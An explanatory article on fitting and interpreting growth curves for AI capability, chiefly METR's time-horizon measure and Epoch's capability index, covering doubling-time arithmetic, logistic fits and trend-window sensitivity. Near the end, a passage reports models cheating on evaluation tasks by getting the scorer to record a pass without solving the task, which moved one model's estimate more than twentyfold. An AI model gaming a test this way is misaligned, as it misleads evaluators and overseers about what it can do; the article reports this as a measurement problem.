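# Fitting and interpreting growth curves for AI capability and revenue

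## Growth rates, doubling times and the measures they are applied to

Researchers, companies and investors often describe the pace of artificial intelligence (AI) by fitting a simple curve to some measure of progress over time. The two measures that get the most attention are the length of task that AI systems can complete, which is tracked by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates these systems, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, which is tracked by the financial press. Growth is usually stated as a doubling time ("the length of task doubles every four months") or a yearly multiple ("revenue grows tenfold a year"), and simple arithmetic converts one into the other. Both make sense only for quantities that can double, which rules out some widely quoted measures of AI progress.

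### From growth rate to doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant. Even savings that earn 2% interest a year grow exponentially, doubling about every 35 years. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) explained the exponential trend on METR's chart as "a doubling in growth", but exponential growth does not require the percentage growth rate to double. If that rate rises, growth is superexponential, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

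Let the quantity start at y₀ and grow at a continuous rate r, meaning that at every moment it increases by the fraction r of its current size per unit of time. After a time t it stands at

y(t) = y₀ · e^(rt)

The doubling time d is the time at which y has reached 2y₀. Put that into the formula and the starting value cancels, which leaves e^(rd) = 2. Taking natural logarithms gives

d = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r

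Because y₀ has dropped out, an exponential takes as long to go from 1 to 2 as from 1,000 to 2,000. A year holds 365/d doublings when d is in days, so

yearly factor = 2^(365/d)

A quantity that grows by a factor of F each year has a doubling time of d = 365 · ln 2 / ln F days. For example, a quantity that grows tenfold a year doubles about every 110 days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the same measure, which differ only in how far back the fitted trend goes. The other columns follow from the formulas above.

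| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per day | Yearly factor | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 0.35% | about 3.6 | 651 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 0.53% | about 7 | 435 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 0.78% | about 17 | 296 days |

So a doubling time without its period is only half a claim. (METR corrected an error in its estimates in March 2026, after it had published these figures.)

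When the doubling time is short, small changes in it greatly change the yearly growth factor. Shifting the 89-day figure by ten days in either direction gives a yearly factor of about 13 to 25. METR's confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days, or a yearly factor of roughly 11 to 5. METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure.

Comparisons between two rates can mislead in a similar way, because "x% faster" could refer to the change in the doubling time, the growth rate or the yearly growth factor. When METR enlarged its set of test tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and METR described progress as 20% more rapid on the new tasks. The same change is a 21% fall in the doubling time, a 26% rise in the growth rate r, and a 50% rise in the yearly factor, from 4.6 to 6.9.

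### Why the charts have a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is as tall as the step from 8 hours to 16. Taking the logarithm of the growth formula shows what this does to an exponential:

ln y = ln y₀ + rt

This is the equation of a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. With logarithms to base 2, the slope is 1/d, and each doubling adds one unit of height. The line on such a chart bends upward when the percentage growth rate is rising and downward when it is falling.

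The range of METR's data makes a logarithmic axis almost unavoidable. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, at tasks that take a person 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, at tasks that take 110 minutes. On an ordinary axis 11 centimetres tall, GPT-2 would sit three hundredths of a millimetre above zero, and every model of its generation would be indistinguishable from zero. The ratio between the two task lengths is about 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. The models were released six years and two months apart, which works out to one doubling about every 193 days. The straight line that Kwa and colleagues fitted through all their models gave a doubling time of 207 days.

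A linear axis also misleads readers about timing. Any exponential curve on a linear axis looks flat for most of its length and then seems to take off shortly before the chart ends, whatever the end date, because the last few doublings account for nearly all the height. The apparent take-off is not evidence that the growth rate has changed.

A logarithmic axis makes large uncertainties look small. METR's January 2026 time-horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The ends of that interval are 2.1 doublings apart, which is six months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days and nine months at 131 days.

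### Which measures can double

The oldest way to track AI progress is accuracy on a benchmark, which is the share of a fixed set of test questions or tasks that a model gets right. Accuracy has a true zero, so going from 20% to 40% is a doubling. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a model at 60% can't double its score, and no constant doubling time can describe accuracy for long. In practice the limit is often lower, because benchmarks contain faulty questions. The error rate avoids the upper limit because it can keep halving, from 4% to 2% to 1%, but the same faulty questions limit how far it can fall.

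Epoch AI, a research institute, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get past such ceilings by merging many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and relates them by

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results, and C is the model's ECI. The index has no maximum because harder benchmarks can still distinguish between models when easier ones no longer can. The slopes also show why accuracy is a poor measure of improvement even well below its ceiling. Epoch compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but have different slopes. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39% to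 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The ECI has no natural zero. Its formula uses only the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each expected score unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every α also leaves the scores unchanged. The data therefore fix neither the zero point nor the size of a unit. Epoch sets both by convention, assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. If Epoch had chosen 10 and 20 instead, the same results would make capability appear to "double" between the two models. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the ratio changes when the same temperatures are converted to 68°F and 50°F.

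Differences on such a scale can still be meaningful. Epoch AI holds that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the index, so it makes sense to measure progress in points a year. The number of points is a convention, but the ratio between two slopes is the same whatever zero and unit are chosen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an example. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported its result that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, on a benchmark index that the company uses. Anthropic therefore made as much progress on the index in one year as it had previously made in about two, but this does not mean that the models became 1.9 times as capable. Outsiders also cannot check much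 of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Each index measures something related to capability, but equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" need a scale on which one more unit always represents the same degree of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI. If Lewis is right, a growth rate in points per year is still a sound description of the index, but what it implies about capability is in doubt.

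Unlike the ECI, the time horizon has a true zero. It is the length of task that an AI system is estimated to complete with 50% probability (METR also publishes an 80% version). Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI system. METR derives the horizon from the system's successes and failures on tasks of known length. A horizon of zero minutes means no task at all, and a two-hour horizon is twice a one-hour horizon in any unit of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length refers to one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, regard measuring capability in an external unit as the key idea of METR's chart. They note that the ECI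 has no such unit, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes its values harder to interpret.

Linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth of the time horizon can describe the same progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that 5 points roughly corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, growth of 15 points a year would equal three doublings, or an eightfold increase. The correspondence is loose, though. Epoch AI lists o3 at 146.8 and GPT-5 at 150, a gap that should multiply the horizon by about 1.6, and METR's January estimates of 121 and 214 minutes differ by a factor of 1.8. But Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost the same as GPT-5 on the index, at 149.9, and its horizon in METR's table is about 50% longer. The intervals around both horizons are wide enough to account for that difference.

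Revenue is the simplest case because it has a true zero and no built-in maximum, and a doubling in dollars is also a doubling in euros at a fixed exchange rate. The difficulty is knowing what a reported figure covers. Instead of the revenue they booked over a year, AI companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue (usually one month's) scaled up to a full year.

### How the time horizon became a reference

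METR devised the time horizon because models kept reaching the top of existing benchmarks. David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the original paper, said on the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that models start near the bottom of a new benchmark and improve until a harder one replaces it, so anyone tracking progress over many years had to compare the difficulty of different tests by feel. Rein and his colleagues wanted a single vertical axis, and in March 2025 Kwa and colleagues proposed the time a task takes a human, because it has no upper limit and applies to a three-second question as well as to a day of programming. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement of the paper, gave another reason, which was that AI agents seemed to fail more because they couldn't string many steps together than because they lacked skill at any single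 step. On 170 tasks, mostly in software, and with models going back to 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

The resulting chart attracted attention well outside the field. An article in The Indian Express, reprinted from the New York Times, compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The article also described researchers and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the AI boom was speeding up or slowing down. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart also helped start the campaign to slow AI development, whose advocates include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

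Some of the METR graph's reach rests on misreadings. Coast FM told its audience that AI was "getting twice as good" every seven months, but what doubles is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans, not capability in general. Critics also argue that the choice of tasks made the graph more striking than it had to be. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that, among tasks of a minute or longer in the original paper, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the "messiest" half, which most resembles real work. It argues that a chart of those results would not have had the same impact. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, compares the graph with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google and finds much shorter time horizons there.

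Human time is an open-ended scale, but a test suite can measure only as far as its tasks allow. METR's January 2026 suite held only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR later marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November 2026, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgement.

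### The order of work

Anyone fitting or judging a growth curve does best to take the steps in order: choose the measure, estimate it for each model or date, fit a trend, test whether another shape fits better, interpret what a doubling means, and only then extrapolate. Kwa and colleagues went through the whole sequence. They chose the time tasks take humans as their measure, estimated a horizon for each model, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. They then compared that line with other curves, checked whether the trend held on messier tasks, and projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

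The order of the steps matters because an early error carries through to every later step, often unnoticed. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days after the set of tasks was revised, with largely the same models, so a decision about measurement changed the trend. Neither the time horizon nor the ECI uses release dates to score a model, so the scores don't depend on the trend later fitted to them. Differences in doubling time have a large effect by the last step. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a working month takes 6.5 doublings, which would last until the end of 2028 at 207 days each, but only until November 2026 at 89.

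## Estimating a time horizon from pass and fail results

Each point on METR's chart summarizes about 1,800 attempts by one AI model at tasks of different lengths. METR fits a curve to these attempts to estimate the model's chance of success at any task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The calculation is simple enough to check by hand. The analyst's choices in the calculation matter little for most models, but for the strongest models of 2026, which pass much of the task suite, a few defensible choices together can more than halve the estimated time horizon.

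### Tasks, human times and runs

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, up from 170. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also revised or dropped tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Of the 228 tasks, 66 are very short, 157 come from HCAST (a broader collection, mostly of software work), and five come from RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems). The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 tasks in each.

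METR estimates a task's human time by timing software engineers as they attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. If four engineers needed 1, 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean would be 2 hours (the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 2 × 8), while the ordinary average would be 3. The geometric mean limits the effect of one slow attempt. METR estimated in a January 2026 note on the limits of its method that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer. For 29% of the tasks, including most of the longer ones, METR has no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate.

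AI models receive the same instructions as the engineers, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a pass or a fail. A model typically attempts each task eight times because its output varies from run to run. The time horizon estimate does not depend on how long the model takes, which is usually much less time than a person would need.

### The success curve

METR assumes that a model's probability p of passing a task depends on the task's human time t as follows:

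p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

The fit supplies two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Its role is easier to see with the formula rearranged to give the odds of success, the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

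Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds by 2^β.

This is a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of human time. It has the same form as the formula behind the ECI, with ln h in place of a model's capability and ln t in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The horizon formulas below use the slope for natural logarithms, so anyone reproducing the fit should check which logarithm the software uses. Nguyen and Fithian write the same curve with base-2 logarithms, which multiplies the slope by ln 2 (about 0.69).

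METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. If S is the share of runs that the model passed on a task and w is the task's weight, the fit maximises the sum over all tasks of

w · [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

Each task's weight is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without the weights, a model that was good at that family would get credit for the same skill 16 times. However, METR found in its March 2026 sensitivity analysis that leaving the weights out changes horizons by less than 10%.

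METR fits each model separately, so the results of a new model don't disturb the estimates for older ones.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a random sample of task families, with repeats allowed, then samples tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. Sampling whole families matters because eight runs at one task, or five similar tasks, provide much less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The interval therefore mainly measures how much the horizon might have differed if METR had built its suite from other tasks of the same kind. METR regards the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

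### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

Solving the success formula for t gives the task length at which a model should succeed with any chosen probability p:

p-horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

On the older suite METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The ratio between them is 10.7, and the slope follows:

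β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.58

With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The curve falls slowly, from a 71% chance of success for Opus 4.5 on a one-hour task to 43% on an eight-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour one.

The 50% and 80% horizons both come from the same two-parameter curve. The curve is symmetric around its midpoint, so if the 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, the 20% horizon must be 10.7 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that puts the 20% horizon at about 52 hours, longer than any task in even the enlarged suite. METR explains that improvement on very long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon, because it flattens the whole curve. In its note, METR recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to support one.

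The data can't support estimates of time horizons at higher reliability levels. The formula gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about seven seconds, but that number reflects the assumed shape of the curve more than any evidence. METR estimates that measuring it properly would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks at every length were impossible to pass, no model could reach a 99% success rate, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

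The interval around the 289-minute estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's note, the author says they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. With the enlarged suite, the estimate rose only modestly, to 320 minutes, but the top of the interval fell from 4.2 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Why failures on easy tasks can raise the horizon

A strong model's horizon lies near the long end of the suite, so most of the evidence about it comes from tasks shorter than the horizon. These tasks determine the left part of the curve, and the horizon estimate then depends on the slope from there to 50%. A gentler slope gives a longer horizon. If a curve is at 80% for one-hour tasks, it reaches 50% at about 10 hours when β is 0.6, but at less than five hours when β is 0.9. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, so a gentler slope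 gives a shorter horizon.

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted the slope. Its code had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the sum it maximised. Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularisation, to avoid fitting noise, but METR had no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero. The penalty made every curve a little too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and lowered the 80% horizons of all models. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

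Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve in the same way, and they remain even when the code is correct. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks that take a few seconds, but AI models do occasionally fail them. A failure that the curve gave a 50% chance lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or about 0.7. A failure with a predicted chance of one in a thousand lowers it by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is about ten times as much. The best fit therefore has a gentler slope, which makes those failures less improbable and moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks.

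METR tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the longest horizon at the time, by replacing its results on every task under 15 minutes with perfect scores and refitting the curve. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. By the formula above, β rose from about 0.6 to 0.9 or more. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large drop at 50%, which fits the explanation, since its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

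### Other curves and other tasks

METR tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve, most of them meant to reduce the influence of failures on easy tasks. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, on the grounds that people also fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly, or minimised squared error, which penalises a surprising failure far less than log loss does. A few methods, such as a rolling average of success over tasks within a factor of two in length, assumed almost nothing about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, estimates of the 50% horizon varied across these methods by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The spread was generally smaller for other models.

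The best-supported change is to fit one slope shared by all AI models. METR tested each method by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the model's success on the missing tasks. A logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both of METR's error measures. A separate slope for each model evidently adds more noise than information. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the data for 26 AI models, also found that the shared slope did better, on 11 of their 12 measures. (They then replaced the straight-line dependence on log time with a spline, which is a flexible curve.) Sharing the slope lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 8 hours 20 minutes.

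The choice of tasks can matter even more than the choice of curve. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so developers could in principle have trained on it. When METR used only the private tasks, the 50% horizon stayed within 5 to 10% of the original for most models, but for Opus 4.6 it dropped 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, mostly from four tasks on which Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of its runs and Opus 4.5 had passed at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 is good at this type of optimisation problem in general.

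### Errors in the human times

The standard calculation and the bootstrap both treat each human time as exact, but the times are approximate. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

These errors don't cancel out. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, so a model that passes them looks stronger than it is. When a four-hour task is instead recorded as taking one hour, failures on it count as failures on an easier task, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

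To estimate the size of the bias, METR first capped human times at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. It then used a technique called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR added random errors of increasing size to the human times, refitted the curve 200 times at each level, and extended the resulting trend back to the point where the noise would be zero. This lowered the standard logistic horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. The technique is unreliable because it extrapolates into a region with no data. Roughly doubling the existing noise left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and raised it by 150% in others, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

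The table combines the choices for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. METR published the adjusted figures and the percentage changes, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from these.

| Success curve | All tasks, as recorded | All tasks, adjusted for noise | Private tasks, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slope for each model | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
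| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull curve, which treats failure like a death in survival statistics | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

The four curves nearly agree after the adjustment for noise, so the shape of the curve matters less than the tasks and their lengths. The shared slope hardly changes, which is another reason to favour it.

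Most of METR's variations lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but other reasonable choices raise them, so the published values aren't necessarily too high. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its human times because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task. But an engineer who works for six hours without success provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, counted those failures and got horizons 28 to 47% longer. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. A consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. METR's choice of engineers could cause such an error, since METR acknowledged in its January note that top engineers, such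 as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals it timed.

### Near the end of the suite

METR estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its time horizon, and needs tasks both shorter and longer than that to do so. No task in the January 2026 suite takes more than 30 hours, and few come close. As models improve, fewer tasks are longer than their horizons, and the estimates come to depend mostly on extrapolating the fitted curve past the longest tasks. If a model passed every run, the fit would give no finite horizon, because a longer one would always match the results slightly better. The suite would then be saturated, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

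The first symptom is a lopsided interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, around an estimate of about 12. The lower end is a little under half the estimate, and the upper end is more than five times as large. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally, partly because there are few long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. The lower end is more trustworthy because it is based on tasks that the model attempted. It is also close to the figures in the last column of the table, so combining several reasonable choices lowers the estimate to about the bottom of the interval.

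By the spring of 2026, METR had stopped giving an exact figure for the strongest model. It reported the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and considered its measurements beyond that point unreliable. A lower bound can't be plotted or fitted like an ordinary estimate. If an analyst enters it as exactly 16 hours, the trend will appear to slow down only because the suite doesn't have enough long tasks to measure a higher value.

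The scoring of cheating runs can change the estimate even more than the choice of curve. A model cheats when it gets the scorer to record a pass without solving the task as intended. Counting these runs as failures lowers the horizon, and counting them as passes raises it. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored them. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, whereas the choice of curve changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 by a factor of 1.5. The two higher figures are also far longer than the longest task, so they depend on the assumed slope as well as the scoring rule, and this model's 50% horizon is barely measured.

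Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, and METR added some in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. These should help to locate the 50% point again, but very long tasks are the hardest to time with real people, so their human times are the most likely to be estimates. METR also included tasks that can't be scored automatically. In one, Newsroom America reported, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. With tasks like this, some of the uncertainty comes from people's judgments about what counts as a pass instead of from the human times.

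### Whether the logistic curve creates the trend

Some critics argue that the exponential trend is built into the method. They say that if a fit uses a logarithmic scale of task length, each additional task a new model solves multiplies its estimated time horizon by a roughly constant factor, which almost automatically produces a straight line on a logarithmic chart. One critic supported this by producing a straight line from only the models' overall accuracy, the task lengths and a fixed slope of 0.7, without using data on which tasks each model had passed.

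Suppose a suite has ten tasks for every doubling of length, starting at one minute, and each model passes everything up to some length and nothing beyond it. A model with 50 passes then has a horizon of 32 minutes, and a model with 60 passes has a horizon of 64. Every ten additional passes double the horizon, and an analyst could calculate it from the accuracy without fitting a logistic curve. So the critic was right that the horizon is close to a translation of accuracy into task length. But the translation doesn't determine whether the next ten passes take four months or four years. If models had stopped passing new tasks in 2024, the same method would have shown no growth since then. Because release dates play no part in estimating the horizon, Nguyen and Fithian regard its exponential growth as entirely empirical.

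The results from other curves support this reply. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours, which is 7.5 doublings longer. METR's alternative curves differ by a factor of 1.5, or 0.6 of a doubling, for the model most sensitive to the choice of curve. No plausible curve could turn that rise into a plateau. When ErnestScribbler varied the human times, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, even when individual horizons changed by far more. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For example, if METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, the recorded lengths of those tasks would be too short and the trend too shallow. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

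The same critics also worry, with better reason, that developers could game the chart. In the original suite, only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that the best models' horizons were moving through in 2025. METR had published a description of each HCAST task, and many in that range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises. A company could train its models on similar problems without seeing the actual tasks, and one or two extra passes would visibly lengthen the horizon. A few failures can also shorten it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours, but the fit put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model had failed all of the few tasks between two and four hours.

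METR's comparison of public and private tasks addresses only part of this worry. It can detect whether a model has memorised published problems, but not whether its training concentrated on the same kinds of problem. Such training can happen even when a company isn't thinking about the chart, because developers train their models heavily on work that a computer can check, and METR's suite consists of such work. In its January note, METR acknowledges that its tasks would have to be more realistic than companies' training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability.

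## Fitting a trend line and computing the doubling time

METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. Repeating the calculation by hand from METR's published estimates shows how much the doubling time depends on which models are included, especially the earliest one.

### The least-squares line

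Let t be a model's release date in days and h its 50% time horizon. The trend line is

log₂ h = a + b · t

Kwa and colleagues fit it by ordinary least squares, which picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Writing y for log₂ h, and t̄ and ȳ for the averages, the slope is

b = Σ (t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

With base-2 logarithms, b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b.

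Here are six of the models from the table that METR published in January 2026, with their release dates added.

| Model | Release date | Days after GPT-4 | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 6.66 |
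| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

The averages are 690 days and 6.23. The numerator is 4,044 and the denominator is 616,790, so b is 0.00656 doublings per day and the horizon doubles about every 152 days. Without GPT-4, the numerator is 386 and the denominator is 45,470, and the doubling time drops to about 118 days.

One model can change the result this much because a point's influence on the slope grows with the square of its distance from the average date. GPT-4 came out 690 days before the average, and 690² is 77% of the sum of the squared distances for all six models. The six-model line is therefore nearly the line from GPT-4 to the middle of the other five, while the five-model line covers only nine months of 2025. Both lines fit well, accounting for 98% of the variance in log horizon with GPT-4 and 92% without it,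 so an analyst can't rely on a good fit to decide which doubling time to report.

### Where the window starts and ends

METR's own doubling times show the same pattern on a larger scale, falling from 196 days when the fit starts in 2019 to 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. METR never ran GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on its enlarged task suite, so the 196-day fit combines old estimates for those three models with new estimates for the rest. METR published no interval for this combined fit. Its interval of 162 to 223 days for the longest window comes from the older suite, which gave almost the same doubling time.

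The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time more in some windows than in others. Replacing the old suite with the new one left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged but shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes a trend line steeper, and the effect is largest when the line covers few doublings.

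A trend fitted to a short window describes the present, but it can be unstable. Kwa and colleagues' first data covered only models from 2023 and 2024 and gave a doubling time of about six months. When they used only the 2024 models, it fell to about three months. They then wrote 66 very short tasks, most of which take a person a few seconds, so that they could measure models as far back as GPT-2. Even rough estimates for these early models help. In a January 2026 note, METR points out that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, because the line spans so many doublings.

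The end of the window also moves as new models are added. According to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's doubling time since 2023 fell to 122.6 days in February 2026, after METR added models including Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger's own fit to the previous six months gave 45.5 days. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts METR's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days after the March correction. The estimate since 2023 moved by a few days each time, whereas a six-month fit can vary much more.

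Anyone who uses these figures also has to choose a window, and the published interval doesn't include the error from a bad choice. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the horizon's growth rate in a model of whether AI progress could speed itself up without more computing power or staff. Tadepalli chose the 131-day figure because it better matches the period in which AI systems have worked on research tasks. That is a growth rate of 1.93 a year in natural logarithms, and he let it vary between 1.57 and 2.36, the ends of METR's interval. The 196-day figure corresponds to 1.29, which is below that range. In his simulations, horizon growth accounts for almost none of the uncertainty in the outcome, but he didn't run them with the 196-day figure.

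### Which models, which dates and what weights

The choice of models, dates and weights usually matters less than the choice of window. The table below shows the results of repeating the six-model fit with one change at a time.

| Change to the fit | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 152 days | 118 days |
| Record-setting models only (Claude Opus 4 left out) | 151 | 120 |
| Points weighted by their precision | 153 | 119 |
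| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 cut by 30% | 158 | 149 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 added at 12 hours | 144 | 107 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 added at 5.3 hours | 156 | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 added at 66 hours | 125 | 68 |

Fitting only the models that set a record when they appeared gives the growth of the frontier, meaning the best available model at each date. If the fit includes every model, the slope also depends partly on how many small, cheap models companies released and when. The difference is tiny here because Claude Opus 4 fell only slightly short of o3. But the record-only rule has its own bias. A model is more likely to set a record if its estimate happens to be too high, and a period without progress leaves no points on the chart. An analyst who uses only records should therefore check how long the gaps between them are.

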